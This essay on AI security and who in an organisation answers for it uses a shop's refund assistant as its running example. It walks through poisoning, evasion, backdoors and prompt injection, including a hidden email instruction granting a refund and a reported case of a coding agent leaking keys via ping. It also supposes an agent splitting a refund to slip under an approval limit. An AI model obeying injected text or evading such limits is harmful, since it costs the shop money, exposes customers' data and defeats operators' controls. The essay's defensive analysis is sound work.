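# Who is responsible for AI security, and how it fits into organisational risk management

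## What does securing an AI system involve, and what does managing its risk mean?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, along with their data, models and tools, against attack, theft and misuse. Part of it is ordinary computer security. A model runs on servers, and an attacker who gets hold of an administrator's password can do as much harm there as on any other system. The rest is specific to AI. A model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns it learns from a large body of training examples, not from rules a developer writes line by line. Someone who can influence those examples, or who finds an input on which the patterns fail, can change what the system does without breaking into anything.

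Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, keeps a catalogue of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools to pursue a goal someone has given it. The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

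The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

### The parts that an attacker can reach

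An online shop might connect a language model to its customer-service inbox. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the model reads the email, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and either replies or issues a refund through the payment system.

An attacker can target several parts of an AI system. One is the training data, meaning both the text the developer used to build the model and any old support emails the shop used to adapt it, a later step called fine-tuning. Another is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy of them more or less has the model.

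Another part of the system is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives when it works on a case. The shop writes some of it as a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. The software fetches the rest for each case: the customer's email, the relevant page of the returns policy and notes on the order. The assistant's tools are the order database, the outgoing mail and the refund function. Hosting all of this requires servers, accounts and access keys. The shop's suppliers include the company that trained the model, the publishers of the training datasets and the volunteers who maintain the software libraries.

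Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A small shop might own its system prompt, its refund function and its customer records, and rent or download nearly everything else.

### The main attacks

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the training data adds or alters examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A fraudster could put the same odd phrase into several genuine complaint emails, wait for staff to approve the refunds, and hope that a model trained on those emails links the phrase with approval. Larger datasets are also exposed. A public dataset is often just a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

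In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In well-known cases, vision systems have mistaken altered stop signs for speed-limit signs. A shop that uses an image model to check photographs of damaged goods could compensate a customer for an undamaged vase.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them. The attacker may be a user typing into a chat window, or a third party who plants the text in an email, document or web page for the assistant to open. NIST calls the second kind indirect prompt injection.

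An attacker can steal a model by breaking into a server and copying the weights. In model extraction, the attacker instead sends the model many queries and infers its design or parameters from the answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. Theft is often preparation for further attacks, since an attacker who knows a model's weights can design stronger attacks on it.

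In a supply-chain compromise, someone tampers with a component, such as a software library, a dataset or a whole pre-trained model, before it reaches the victim. Researchers have planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off) in models and found that some survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. A buyer can often check open-source code for problems by reading it, but doing the same with a file of weights is much harder and may be impossible.

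Indirect prompt injection is the obvious worry for the refund assistant, because the system prompt and the customer's email reach the model through the same channel. No marker reliably makes the model treat some words as instructions and others only as material to work on. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable separation.

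An email to a shop's AI assistant about a broken parcel might also contain, in white letters on a white background, a note that management has approved a full refund. The shop can't protect itself by ignoring email from strangers, because answering them is the assistant's job. The harm depends largely on which tools the assistant can use. If it can send mail, an injected message could make it forward private correspondence to the attacker, or send the same malicious message to everyone in a contact list, as a computer worm would. If it can issue refunds, an injected message could cost the shop money.

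Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others, and companies filter incoming text for anything that looks like a command. Both measures help, but neither stops every attack, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any measure of this type will. If a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. That prompt may be very hard to find, so testing and filtering are still worth doing to make attacks harder. But in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Apostol Vassilev judged that attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

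Designers can assume that some injections will succeed, and build the system so that a successful one gains the attacker little. Vassilev and colleagues mention splitting the work between models with different permissions. In the shop, the model that reads email would have no access to the refund function. It would fill in a short form (order number, type of complaint) and pass it to a separate component, which never receives the customer's email.

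### Where AI security stops

AI safety is the wider concern with harm from AI systems, including harm that involves no attacker. If the assistant misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong order, that is a malfunction. Suppose instead that it is told to clear the inbox by evening and splits one large refund into several small ones to get under an approval limit. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls this kind of event a "control incident", meaning that an agent takes a significant action that breaks the operator's rules or security measures, though neither the operator nor any adversary directed it to. If a hidden line in a customer's email had prompted the same split refund, it would have been a security incident. The finance department might not be able to tell the two apart at first, and a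 hard limit inside the payment system would help with both.

Misuse is a borderline case for AI security. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) groups it with malfunction and unintended actions, apart from cyberattacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues, however, count it as an attack when someone deliberately gets round the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a model. Their approach seems more useful for a company, because the techniques for getting round restrictions are often the same whatever the attacker wants from the model.

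Using AI for cyber defence is another separate activity, in which a company uses a model to find flaws in its software, for instance, or to sort security alerts. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, lists this separately from managing the cybersecurity risk of AI systems. The two overlap because a defensive model is itself an AI system that someone may attack. For example, researchers were already poisoning spam filters in 2008.

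### The vocabulary of risk

Risk management covers how an organisation decides questions such as whether a shop should switch the refund function on, given many attacks and only partial defences. A catalogue of attacks doesn't settle such questions, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide them.

Risk can be defined as a combination of the extent to which a possible event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be if the event occurred. Most organisations shorten this to likelihood and impact. A control is a technical or procedural measure that lowers a risk. For example, a filter on incoming email is a control, and so is a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and there is always some with prompt injection.

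Risk tolerance is the amount of a given risk that an organisation's leaders have agreed to accept. NIST declines to recommend a level because it depends too much on the application. That seems right, since a hospital pharmacy would have good reason to tolerate far less risk than a seller of phone cases, even if both ran the same assistant on the same model.

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, each with an owner, an estimate and a response. Departments often keep their own registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, explains how technology risk registers can contribute to an overall view of the enterprise's risk.

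The responsible person does the work and the accountable person answers for the result, though everyday speech treats the two words as synonyms. An engineer who writes the code for a refund limit is responsible for it. If the limit is far too generous, the accountable person has to explain that to the board. Several people can share responsibility for a control, but accountability works better when one person holds it, since otherwise each person can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

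### One risk from start to finish

Suppose the shop is about to switch on its assistant. Somebody first has to identify the risk and word it carefully. "Prompt injection" would be a poor entry for the risk register because it names a technique but not what the shop could lose. A better entry would say that a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and the shop pays a refund it does not owe.

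The shop then assesses the likelihood and impact of an attack. The likelihood is high because anyone with an email account can try, an attempt costs almost nothing, and a fraudster whose message fails can reword it and send it again. The impact depends more on the refund function than on the model. It is greater if the function can pay into any account rather than only the card the customer used, if refunds have no upper limit, and if nobody checks them before the money leaves. If all three are true, the shop should rate the risk as high and well outside its tolerance.

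The shop can also have its own staff attack the assistant before launch, which is called red teaming. A successful attack shows that the assistant is vulnerable, but failed attacks are weaker evidence that it is secure, because real attackers may have more time, more resources or better luck than the testers.

Treatment means choosing how to respond to the risk. The shop could avoid the risk by removing the refund function and letting the assistant only draft replies. It could also transfer part of the cost to an insurer, or accept the risk. It decides to reduce the risk instead. Engineers add checks to the payment system, outside the model, where no wording in an email can alter them. The system now refunds an order only if it exists and hasn't already been refunded, and sends the money only to the card used for the purchase. Staff must approve large refunds. The shop also filters incoming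 email but doesn't rely on the filter.

Some risk remains, because a real customer with a real order can still slip in a hidden instruction and get a small refund that the facts don't justify. This is much like lying to a human clerk, which shops have always had to live with, although a program can send thousands of such emails. The accountable owner compares the remaining risk with the tolerance that the leaders have set. If it fits, the owner accepts it, and the decision goes in the register with the reasons. If it doesn't, the shop needs to add another control or remove the assistant's refund function.

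The shop then has to monitor the assistant. It logs every refund and looks for odd patterns, such as a sudden rise in small claims or a run of emails with nearly the same text. It also repeats the assessment from time to time, because a test measures a system's weaknesses only at the moment of testing. Attackers find new methods, and suppliers replace one version of a model with another. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, which the agency presents as support for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The shop's own changes matter just as much. If it later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, the old entry in the register no longer describes the running system, and somebody has to identify again what could go wrong.

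## Is AI security chiefly a technical task or an organisational duty?

The shop with the refund assistant needed its engineers to build checks into the payment system and its leaders to decide how much fraud they would tolerate. Writers on AI security disagree about which kind of work matters more. Some think the weakness is in the models and only engineering can remove it. Others think the organisation makes the decisive choices: what the system may read, do and connect to, and who accepts the remaining risk. A third group sees most of the problem as ordinary cybersecurity with a few additions.

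These views overlap, and several of the people below could agree with two of them, but they lead companies to spend differently. A company that attributes security problems to the models will pay for better models and designs, while one that attributes them to its own choices will appoint someone to make those choices. A company that sees little new in AI security will assign it to its existing security team.

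### The engineering view

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compare a language model to a drive-through worker. If a customer orders a cheeseburger and also asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker won't hand over the money. The worker knows what the job is, who is asking and what customers normally want, and stops when something seems off. A language model handles all of this as text, and it tends to answer where a person would check with the boss. Vendors can block known tricks, but Schneier and Raghavan think the supply of new ones is endless, and that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science". If they are right, a company's risk management won't make the model itself any harder to fool.

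They don't know whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel can ever be immune. For the drive-through, they recommend an agent that is trained narrowly on food-ordering language and passes everything else to a manager. That is a decision about what the system is for, so even their answer is not purely technical.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to using AI to catch attacks on AI. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%. If a fraudster sends the shop a thousand emails and a filter catches 99%, ten get through. Willison prefers designs that limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds.

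*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs of this kind for agents built on large language models (LLMs). All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

In the strictest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot built this way might send a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings, and do nothing else. A looser design makes the model commit to its steps before it reads anything untrusted. An attacker then can't add a step but can still corrupt what goes into one, such as the body of an email that the assistant was going to send anyway. Another design has a separate model read each document and return only a yes or no, and another deletes the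 customer's words from the prompt before the model writes its answer. Willison's 2023 proposal uses a privileged model, which has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

### CaMeL and its price

The remaining design underlies CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. They had found a gap in the two-model arrangement. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model plans this correctly, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the email, and an attacker who wrote part of that email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan still runs as intended, but the reminder goes to the attacker.

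In CaMeL, the privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's reminder, the program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract his address, and sends the reminder there. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and anything computed from a tagged value inherits the tag. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small function that returns "allow" or "deny" (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy for the mail tool might allow known recipients and ask the user about anyone else. Because each policy checks one tool call at a time, it can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as "every ticket that the agent opens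 must be closed by the end".

For the shop, the program would read the customer's email, extract the order number and complaint type, look up the order, and refund the original card if the order qualifies. A hidden line about management approval might still make the quarantined model misclassify the complaint. But it couldn't add a step that forwards the shop's mail to a stranger, because the model that writes the steps never receives that line.

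Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints the results for two models. None of 963 attacks succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished varied much more, from 63% to 81% across the four areas with o4-mini-high and from 1% to 54% with Gemini.

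Other groups have found that designs of this type can make systems less useful. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared its own design with defences that, like CaMeL, enforce rules in the software around the model. The defences that let through slightly fewer attacks than its design were less than half as useful. On open-ended tasks, defences that fix their plan in advance completed almost no work. Because the paper promotes a rival design, its test set-up may have put the other defences at some disadvantage.

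*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks happen because it plans before it sees the data. If a customer's email turns out to be about two parcels, an ordinary agent adds a step, but CaMeL can only follow the program it already has. Its security policies also stop it from finishing some tasks. With policy checks switched on, it finished 18 of 48 tasks in tests by Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). They quote the makers of a similar system as saying that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". In other words, some of what people ask agents to do is unsafe however well anyone builds the agent.

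The loss of usefulness from this defence seems to be shrinking. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in systems where several agents share the work. Applying CaMeL to each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the strongest models lost much less usefulness than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent pasted text from a website into its request to another, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Also separating instructions from data in these handovers reduced the success rate to zero.

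KAIROS, the design by Hempel and colleagues, runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and can delay a doubtful action until its consequences are clearer. On AgentDojo it reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% while the agent stayed about as useful as before. A 2.7% rate still fails Willison's standard. Benchmarks may also make defences in general look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses tasks that change more as the agent works, found that several defences lost far more usefulness there than on AgentDojo.

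### The organisational view

The best technical argument for the organisational view comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Security professionals, including Vassilev and colleagues, often compare the two attacks. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming.

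SQL injection can be fixed because databases treat commands and data differently. A language model has no such distinction, because it receives all its input as one sequence of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). In David C's view, training and filtering only add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attacker may gain control of any tool the model can use, and ask how bad that would be. David C also repeats a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should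 have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. This gives the shop another reason to keep the refund function away from the model that reads customers' emails.

Most of this is advice to engineers, but David C also addresses the organisation's risk owners. They need to know that no product will remove the risk, and that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Engineers can estimate that risk, but few have the power to cancel a product. The history of SQL injection also suggests that knowing about an attack is not enough to prevent it. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

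CompTIA, which sells IT certifications, goes further in *AI Security Risks Every Regulated Organization Must Know* (2026). It lists leaving AI security to the IT department as a common mistake and says that "AI security is an organizational responsibility". Its best argument is that some failures raise no alarm. For example, a fraud-detection model with corrupted training data keeps running, and the problem turns up in an audit or a lawsuit. The point is reasonable, although the article ends by recommending CompTIA's own AI security certificate.

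### The view that most of it is ordinary cybersecurity

Security engineers have spent decades building safe systems out of untrusted parts. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) want engineers to treat the model the way an operating system treats a program, as useful but possibly hostile. They apply old principles: a component should have only the permissions its task requires (least privilege), every request should pass a check that it can't bypass (complete mediation), and secrets shouldn't flow where they don't belong.

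They examined eleven attacks on real agents and found that each broke familiar principles. In one, a hidden instruction in a file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with "ping", a command for testing network connections. Ping looks up an address by sending a message to an outside server, and an attacker can hide data in that message. The developers required human approval for many commands that could leak data, but not for ping. A security engineer in 2005 would have recognised every part of this attack except the hidden instruction.

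Others argue similarly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email, and argues that a good operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrids of language models and conventional software that inherit conventional software's problems. Cosgrove (2026) states the boldest version in the title of an opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*.

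That title overstates the case, and Christodorescu and colleagues are more careful. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app does a fixed job. An agent's job changes with every request, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn a request in plain English into a correct list of permissions. Tracking information is also difficult, because a model mixes everything it reads. If every output has to carry the labels of every input, everything is soon labelled secret and the labels become useless. The "few additions" to ordinary cybersecurity therefore include some hard open research problems. Christodorescu and colleagues agree with David C on the central technical point, and expect persistent attackers always to get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

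Ordinary cybersecurity was never purely technical either. Least privilege means giving the refund assistant only the permissions it needs, but someone has to decide which permissions those are. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this to an authorised user, administrator or developer, and point out that a perfectly enforced policy can still be the wrong one. So anyone who accepts this third view still has to ask who in the organisation should set the rules.

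### From "no complete fix" to "someone must accept the risk"

Christodorescu and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues report that when researchers tailored attacks to published defences in 2025 and 2026, the attacks usually succeeded, and that a large public competition produced successful attacks on every frontier model it tested. These results may not be enough on their own to support the organisational view, which holds that AI security is an organisational duty because no complete fix exists and someone must therefore accept the residual risk.

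The first step also needs the premise that the organisation will deploy the system anyway, since a shop could instead avoid the risk of injected refunds by removing the refund function. The step is then sound, though modest. An organisation that deploys a system some attacks can beat has taken on a risk, whether or not anybody agreed to it. The shop can have a named person review the estimate and decide whether to accept that risk, or it can discover the risk later through its losses.

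The second step doesn't follow. Bridges carry residual risk too, and nobody concludes that bridge safety is chiefly a matter for management. The argument doesn't show how large the residual risk is, and good engineering may make it smaller than the risk of a dishonest clerk. It also applies David C's claim about language models to whole systems, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design can keep a system secure even when its model is vulnerable. The claim is also an uncertain forecast, since David C writes "may never" and Schneier and Raghavan say that nobody knows.

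Accepting a risk doesn't reduce it, either. After the shop's owner signs the risk register, the assistant is as easy to fool as it was before. And if an injected email makes the assistant leak customer records, most of the harm falls on customers, who never agreed to take the risk.

A better argument for the organisational view comes from the engineers' own measurements. CaMeL stops nearly every attack on the benchmark but, in some tests, fails more than half of the ordinary tasks. An undefended agent completes more tasks but lets more attacks through. A competent team could build either for the shop. Which is better depends on what a stolen refund costs, what an unanswered customer costs, and how much staff time is available for the cases the agent can't finish. Knowing more about language models won't settle that choice, and the shop would still face it if the residual risk were tiny, provided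 the safer design cost enough. The engineering remains just as important, because without CaMeL and its successors the shop would have fewer and worse options.

### The paperwork objection

The most serious objection to the organisational view is that an organisation can accept a duty without anyone carrying it out. It writes a policy, forms a committee and adds a row to the risk register. Legal then assumes that security has checked an AI assistant, security assumes that the product team has, and the product team points to the policy. Wilson (2026), in *A live operational risk*, an opinion piece on AI agents, sums up the complaint: "AI governance exists on paper. Enforcement doesn't." CompTIA's remedy shows how easily responsibility is left unassigned. It calls for "shared understanding across leadership, security, compliance, and policy teams", which names four groups but no responsible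 person, though the same article later recommends defined ownership of risk decisions.

Some evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security company Arkose Labs. Nearly all of them (97%) expected a serious security or fraud incident involving AI agents within a year, yet on average only 6% of security budgets went to that risk. Only 26% of the leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose publishes research on this danger and has an interest in alarming people about it, so the 97% figure deserves some suspicion. Still, the gap between expectations and spending is roughly what one would expect if everyone thought the problem belonged to somebody else.

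Paperwork can also be worse than nothing. A signed form reassures people, and people who feel reassured stop looking.

Defenders of the organisational view can reply that this objection applies only to duties without an owner or any power. If one person has the authority to delay the launch, remove a tool or pay for a safer design, and must answer for the result, it is much harder for everyone to wait for someone else to act. Software also has to enforce the decisions. Christodorescu and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule that a program checks before each action, and the shop's refund limit is a policy in this sense because it is built into the payment system. A sceptical director could go through the register and ask where the system enforces each control. The objection still applies to any control that exists only in a document.

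Leaving everything to the engineers doesn't avoid the problem. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, acknowledges that the system depends on "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". It also raises concerns about fatigue, since people who must approve every action soon approve everything. If nobody is responsible for writing the shop's policies, a programmer will hastily choose defaults that determine how much fraud the shop tolerates.

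I find the reply convincing, but it only describes how a well-run organisation would behave. We have little evidence about whether real organisations behave this way, or whether those that do suffer fewer breaches as a result.

### A test to apply to any failure

After a particular failure, one can ask: would more technical skill, without more authority, have prevented it?

The ping attack on Claude Code was probably a technical problem. The developers already controlled which commands needed approval, but they missed that ping could carry data out. The same is true of the agents that passed website text to one another as trusted instructions, since a better protocol fixed that without needing senior approval.

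Now suppose the shop's engineers knew that unlimited refunds were dangerous and asked for a cap, but the sales director refused because it would delay the launch. A more skilled team would not have helped in this case, because the director would still have refused the cap.

Looking further back sometimes changes the answer. If nobody on the team had heard of prompt injection, more skill would have helped. But if the team had asked for training and the finance department had refused, the test applies to that refusal too, and there the team lacked authority. If the attack was new to everyone, neither skill nor authority would have kept it out. It is then worth asking instead whether the damage was worse because the assistant had a tool it didn't need, and whether an engineer overlooked that tool or was overruled.

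## Who inside an organisation should answer for AI security?

When a sales director refuses the cap on refunds that the shop's engineers asked for, somebody should be able to say whether the director had the authority to make that decision. The usual candidates are the board, the chief information security officer (CISO), a chief AI officer, the manager whose department uses the system, the machine learning team, and a committee drawn from several departments. None of them has both the knowledge and the authority to answer for everything, so it makes more sense to name one person for each decision.

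### What each candidate can decide, and what it can't see

The board can set the shop's tolerance for fraud, pay for a safer design, or forbid any AI system to move money. It may have legal duties of oversight, but it mostly knows what managers tell it. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that only 54% of organisations regularly brief their board on AI governance, and that the briefings tend to cover broad trends. Senior people may also be too optimistic. In a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by Heimdal, a security company, 29% of senior executives in the US thought their organisation had AI risk under control, against 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it (TechRound, 2026). In the UK the figures were 18% and 11%. The staff could be too pessimistic, but they are closer to the systems. A board that tries to answer for AI security by itself will probably approve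 a sensible general policy without ever learning that the refund function has no upper limit.

The CISO can set security standards, order tests and, in many companies, block a launch. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) describes CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance, whereas in early 2025 they were mainly deciding whether to block or allow AI tools. A CISO knows how attackers work but not how much an unanswered complaint costs the shop. Making the CISO responsible usually fails when the CISO lacks the authority to enforce decisions, because the sales director can overrule the CISO and leave them to explain any resulting loss.

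Control of the budget is a fair test of that power. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, reports a survey of 113 CISOs by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* gives more figures from what appears to be the same survey. Among CISOs who felt confident about managing AI risk over the next two years, 81% controlled the AI security budget and 74% said ownership of AI governance was clear. Among the less confident, the figures were 50% and 40%. The groups were small, and the survey measured confidence rather than security, but it would be odd to hold someone accountable for a risk that they can't spend anything to reduce.

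Some companies now have a chief AI officer, who directs how the whole organisation uses AI. *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024), a paper for the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), said that most of the security duties it listed might soon move from the CISO to this officer. A chief AI officer can choose models and suppliers, and would notice if three departments were building the same risky assistant. But the job is to get AI into use, and many controls slow that down. Schellman makes the general point that an executive who assesses the risk of their own decision has a reason to rate it low. A chief AI officer may also miss an attack that starts outside the AI systems, for example with a stolen administrator's password.

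The head of customer service is the refund assistant's business owner, the manager whose department uses it. They know what a wrongly refused refund costs and how often human clerks make the same mistake, and they can decide whether the assistant is worth having. They probably can't see how a customer's email could take control of the assistant's tools, because the assistant works well in every demonstration. Business owners who decide alone also tend to put the launch date first.

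The machine learning team sees far more of the model's behaviour and can change the design. It should not decide how much fraud the shop tolerates, although it will do so by accident if nobody else does. Its technical view is also partial. OffSec's *Who Secures AI When It Touches Every Security Team?* (2026) observes that separate teams may test, monitor and secure an AI system and investigate incidents, and that none of them sees the whole path of an attack. OffSec sells training courses to all of these teams, but the observation fits the shop. The machine learning team might notice that the model has summarised an email strangely, while only finance sees where the money went.

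The IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes how Randstad, a recruitment company, divides responsibility for AI. The legal and data protection department runs AI governance, a working group handles daily business, a steering committee makes the key decisions, and a separate board advises on ethics. This is a reasonable way to collect knowledge, especially for a company that works under many countries' laws. But a committee is a poor place to put accountability, because each member can point to the others, and it can't meet quickly enough if the assistant starts making unauthorised payments overnight. Even the CSA's *AI Security Governance* (2025), which advises organisations to make ownership clear, suggests a "data governance council" as one possible owner of AI risk decisions.

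Schellman recommends that one executive remain accountable, while security, legal, engineering and the departments that use AI supply the knowledge that the executive lacks. This avoids most of the problems above, but the executive still both approves the system and judges its risk, so the organisation also needs someone who is free to disagree.

### The three lines

The "three lines" model is an older answer to that problem. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), the UK's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published its own version in 2013. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020 because a business also has to take risks to succeed. Its *Statements of Position* include a further update from 8 July 2026.

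In the current version of the Three Lines Model, the first line consists of the managers and staff who own a risk and run the controls that limit it. Specialists in the second line give them expertise, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks whether all of this works. As Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, internal auditors report to the board so that they can raise problems without undue influence, and they make no management decisions.

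At the shop, the head of customer service and the engineers are in the first line. They run the email filter, the refund checks and the logs. A security specialist who reviews the design, or attacks the assistant before launch, does second-line work. Six months later, an internal auditor might check a sample of refunds against the limits and ask who approved those limits.

The security department is harder to place. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Marks notes that information security staff design and operate controls, which is first-line work, but also advise and challenge others. If the shop's security team runs the email filter and then judges whether it is good enough, the team is assessing its own work. Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, thinks the new definition of the second line could cover almost anyone, and asks which decisions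 by a board or senior manager the model would change.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to such models, recommends managing testing separately from development, so that testers can correct the developers' course. This means the team that built an AI assistant shouldn't certify it. The same rule applies within the security department, where the person who runs a filter shouldn't also sign the report on it.

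Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which is about companies that develop AI, argues that the three lines model could also expose gaps in coverage and help a board oversee its managers. That depends on the lines communicating with each other. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, to whom the company sells software. Only 9% said their organisation had a mature way of combining the work of its different assurance teams, and 60% said theirs had barely begun or not begun. A board in that position may get separate reports on the assistant from security, risk and audit, and have to work out whether they describe the same problem.

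### Responsibility charts

The three lines sort people by their relation to a risk, but they don't set out who decides what. For that, many organisations use a RACI chart, which lists tasks or decisions and gives people one of four roles in each: responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Those consulted give their views before the decision, and those informed hear about it afterwards. Only one person should be accountable for each task or decision.

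A series of papers from the CSA applies this method to AI. The first, by Huang and Huang, covers training data, models and the handling of vulnerabilities. For each duty, they suggest a RACI assignment, steps for carrying it out, and ways to measure and monitor it. The second paper covers governance, risk and compliance, and the third, on AI tools and applications (2025), includes suppliers and employees' use of generative AI.

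For example, one duty is to make sure that training data is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. The data management team is responsible, the chief data officer is accountable, the legal and compliance departments are consulted, and the security team is informed. But tampering with training data is an attack, known as data poisoning, and the security team, which knows most about attackers, hears about the checks only afterwards. A company worried about poisoning would do better to consult the security team too.

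Huang and Huang offer their role assignments for reference only and tell organisations to adapt them. They advise writing down the duties first, then choosing a role for each, and only then finding the team to fill it. This order helps because a company that starts from its existing departments tends to list what those departments already do. However, one of the roles on their list is simply "Management", which covers the chief executive, the CISO, the finance chief and several others, so it doesn't identify which of them should explain why a refund went out.

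### A chart for the refund assistant

A chart for the shop might look like this:

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the use | Customer service project manager | Head of customer service | CISO, machine learning lead, legal | Chief operating officer |
| Granting tool access (refund function) | Payments engineers | Finance director | CISO, machine learning lead | Head of customer service |
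| Accepting residual risk | Risk analyst | Chief operating officer | CISO, finance director, head of customer service, legal | Board |
| Red-team testing | Testers who did not build the assistant | CISO | Machine learning and payments teams | Chief operating officer, finance director |
| Shutting the system down | Engineer on call | CISO | Nobody in an emergency | Chief operating officer, finance director, head of customer service |

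The head of customer service approves the use because the first question is whether the shop needs an assistant for this work. That approval doesn't cover the refund function. Anyone who wants to connect the assistant to the payment system has to persuade its owner, the finance director, who has no particular reason to want the assistant and will ask about limits. Outgoing mail and the order database need their own rows because other people own those tools and the possible harm is different.

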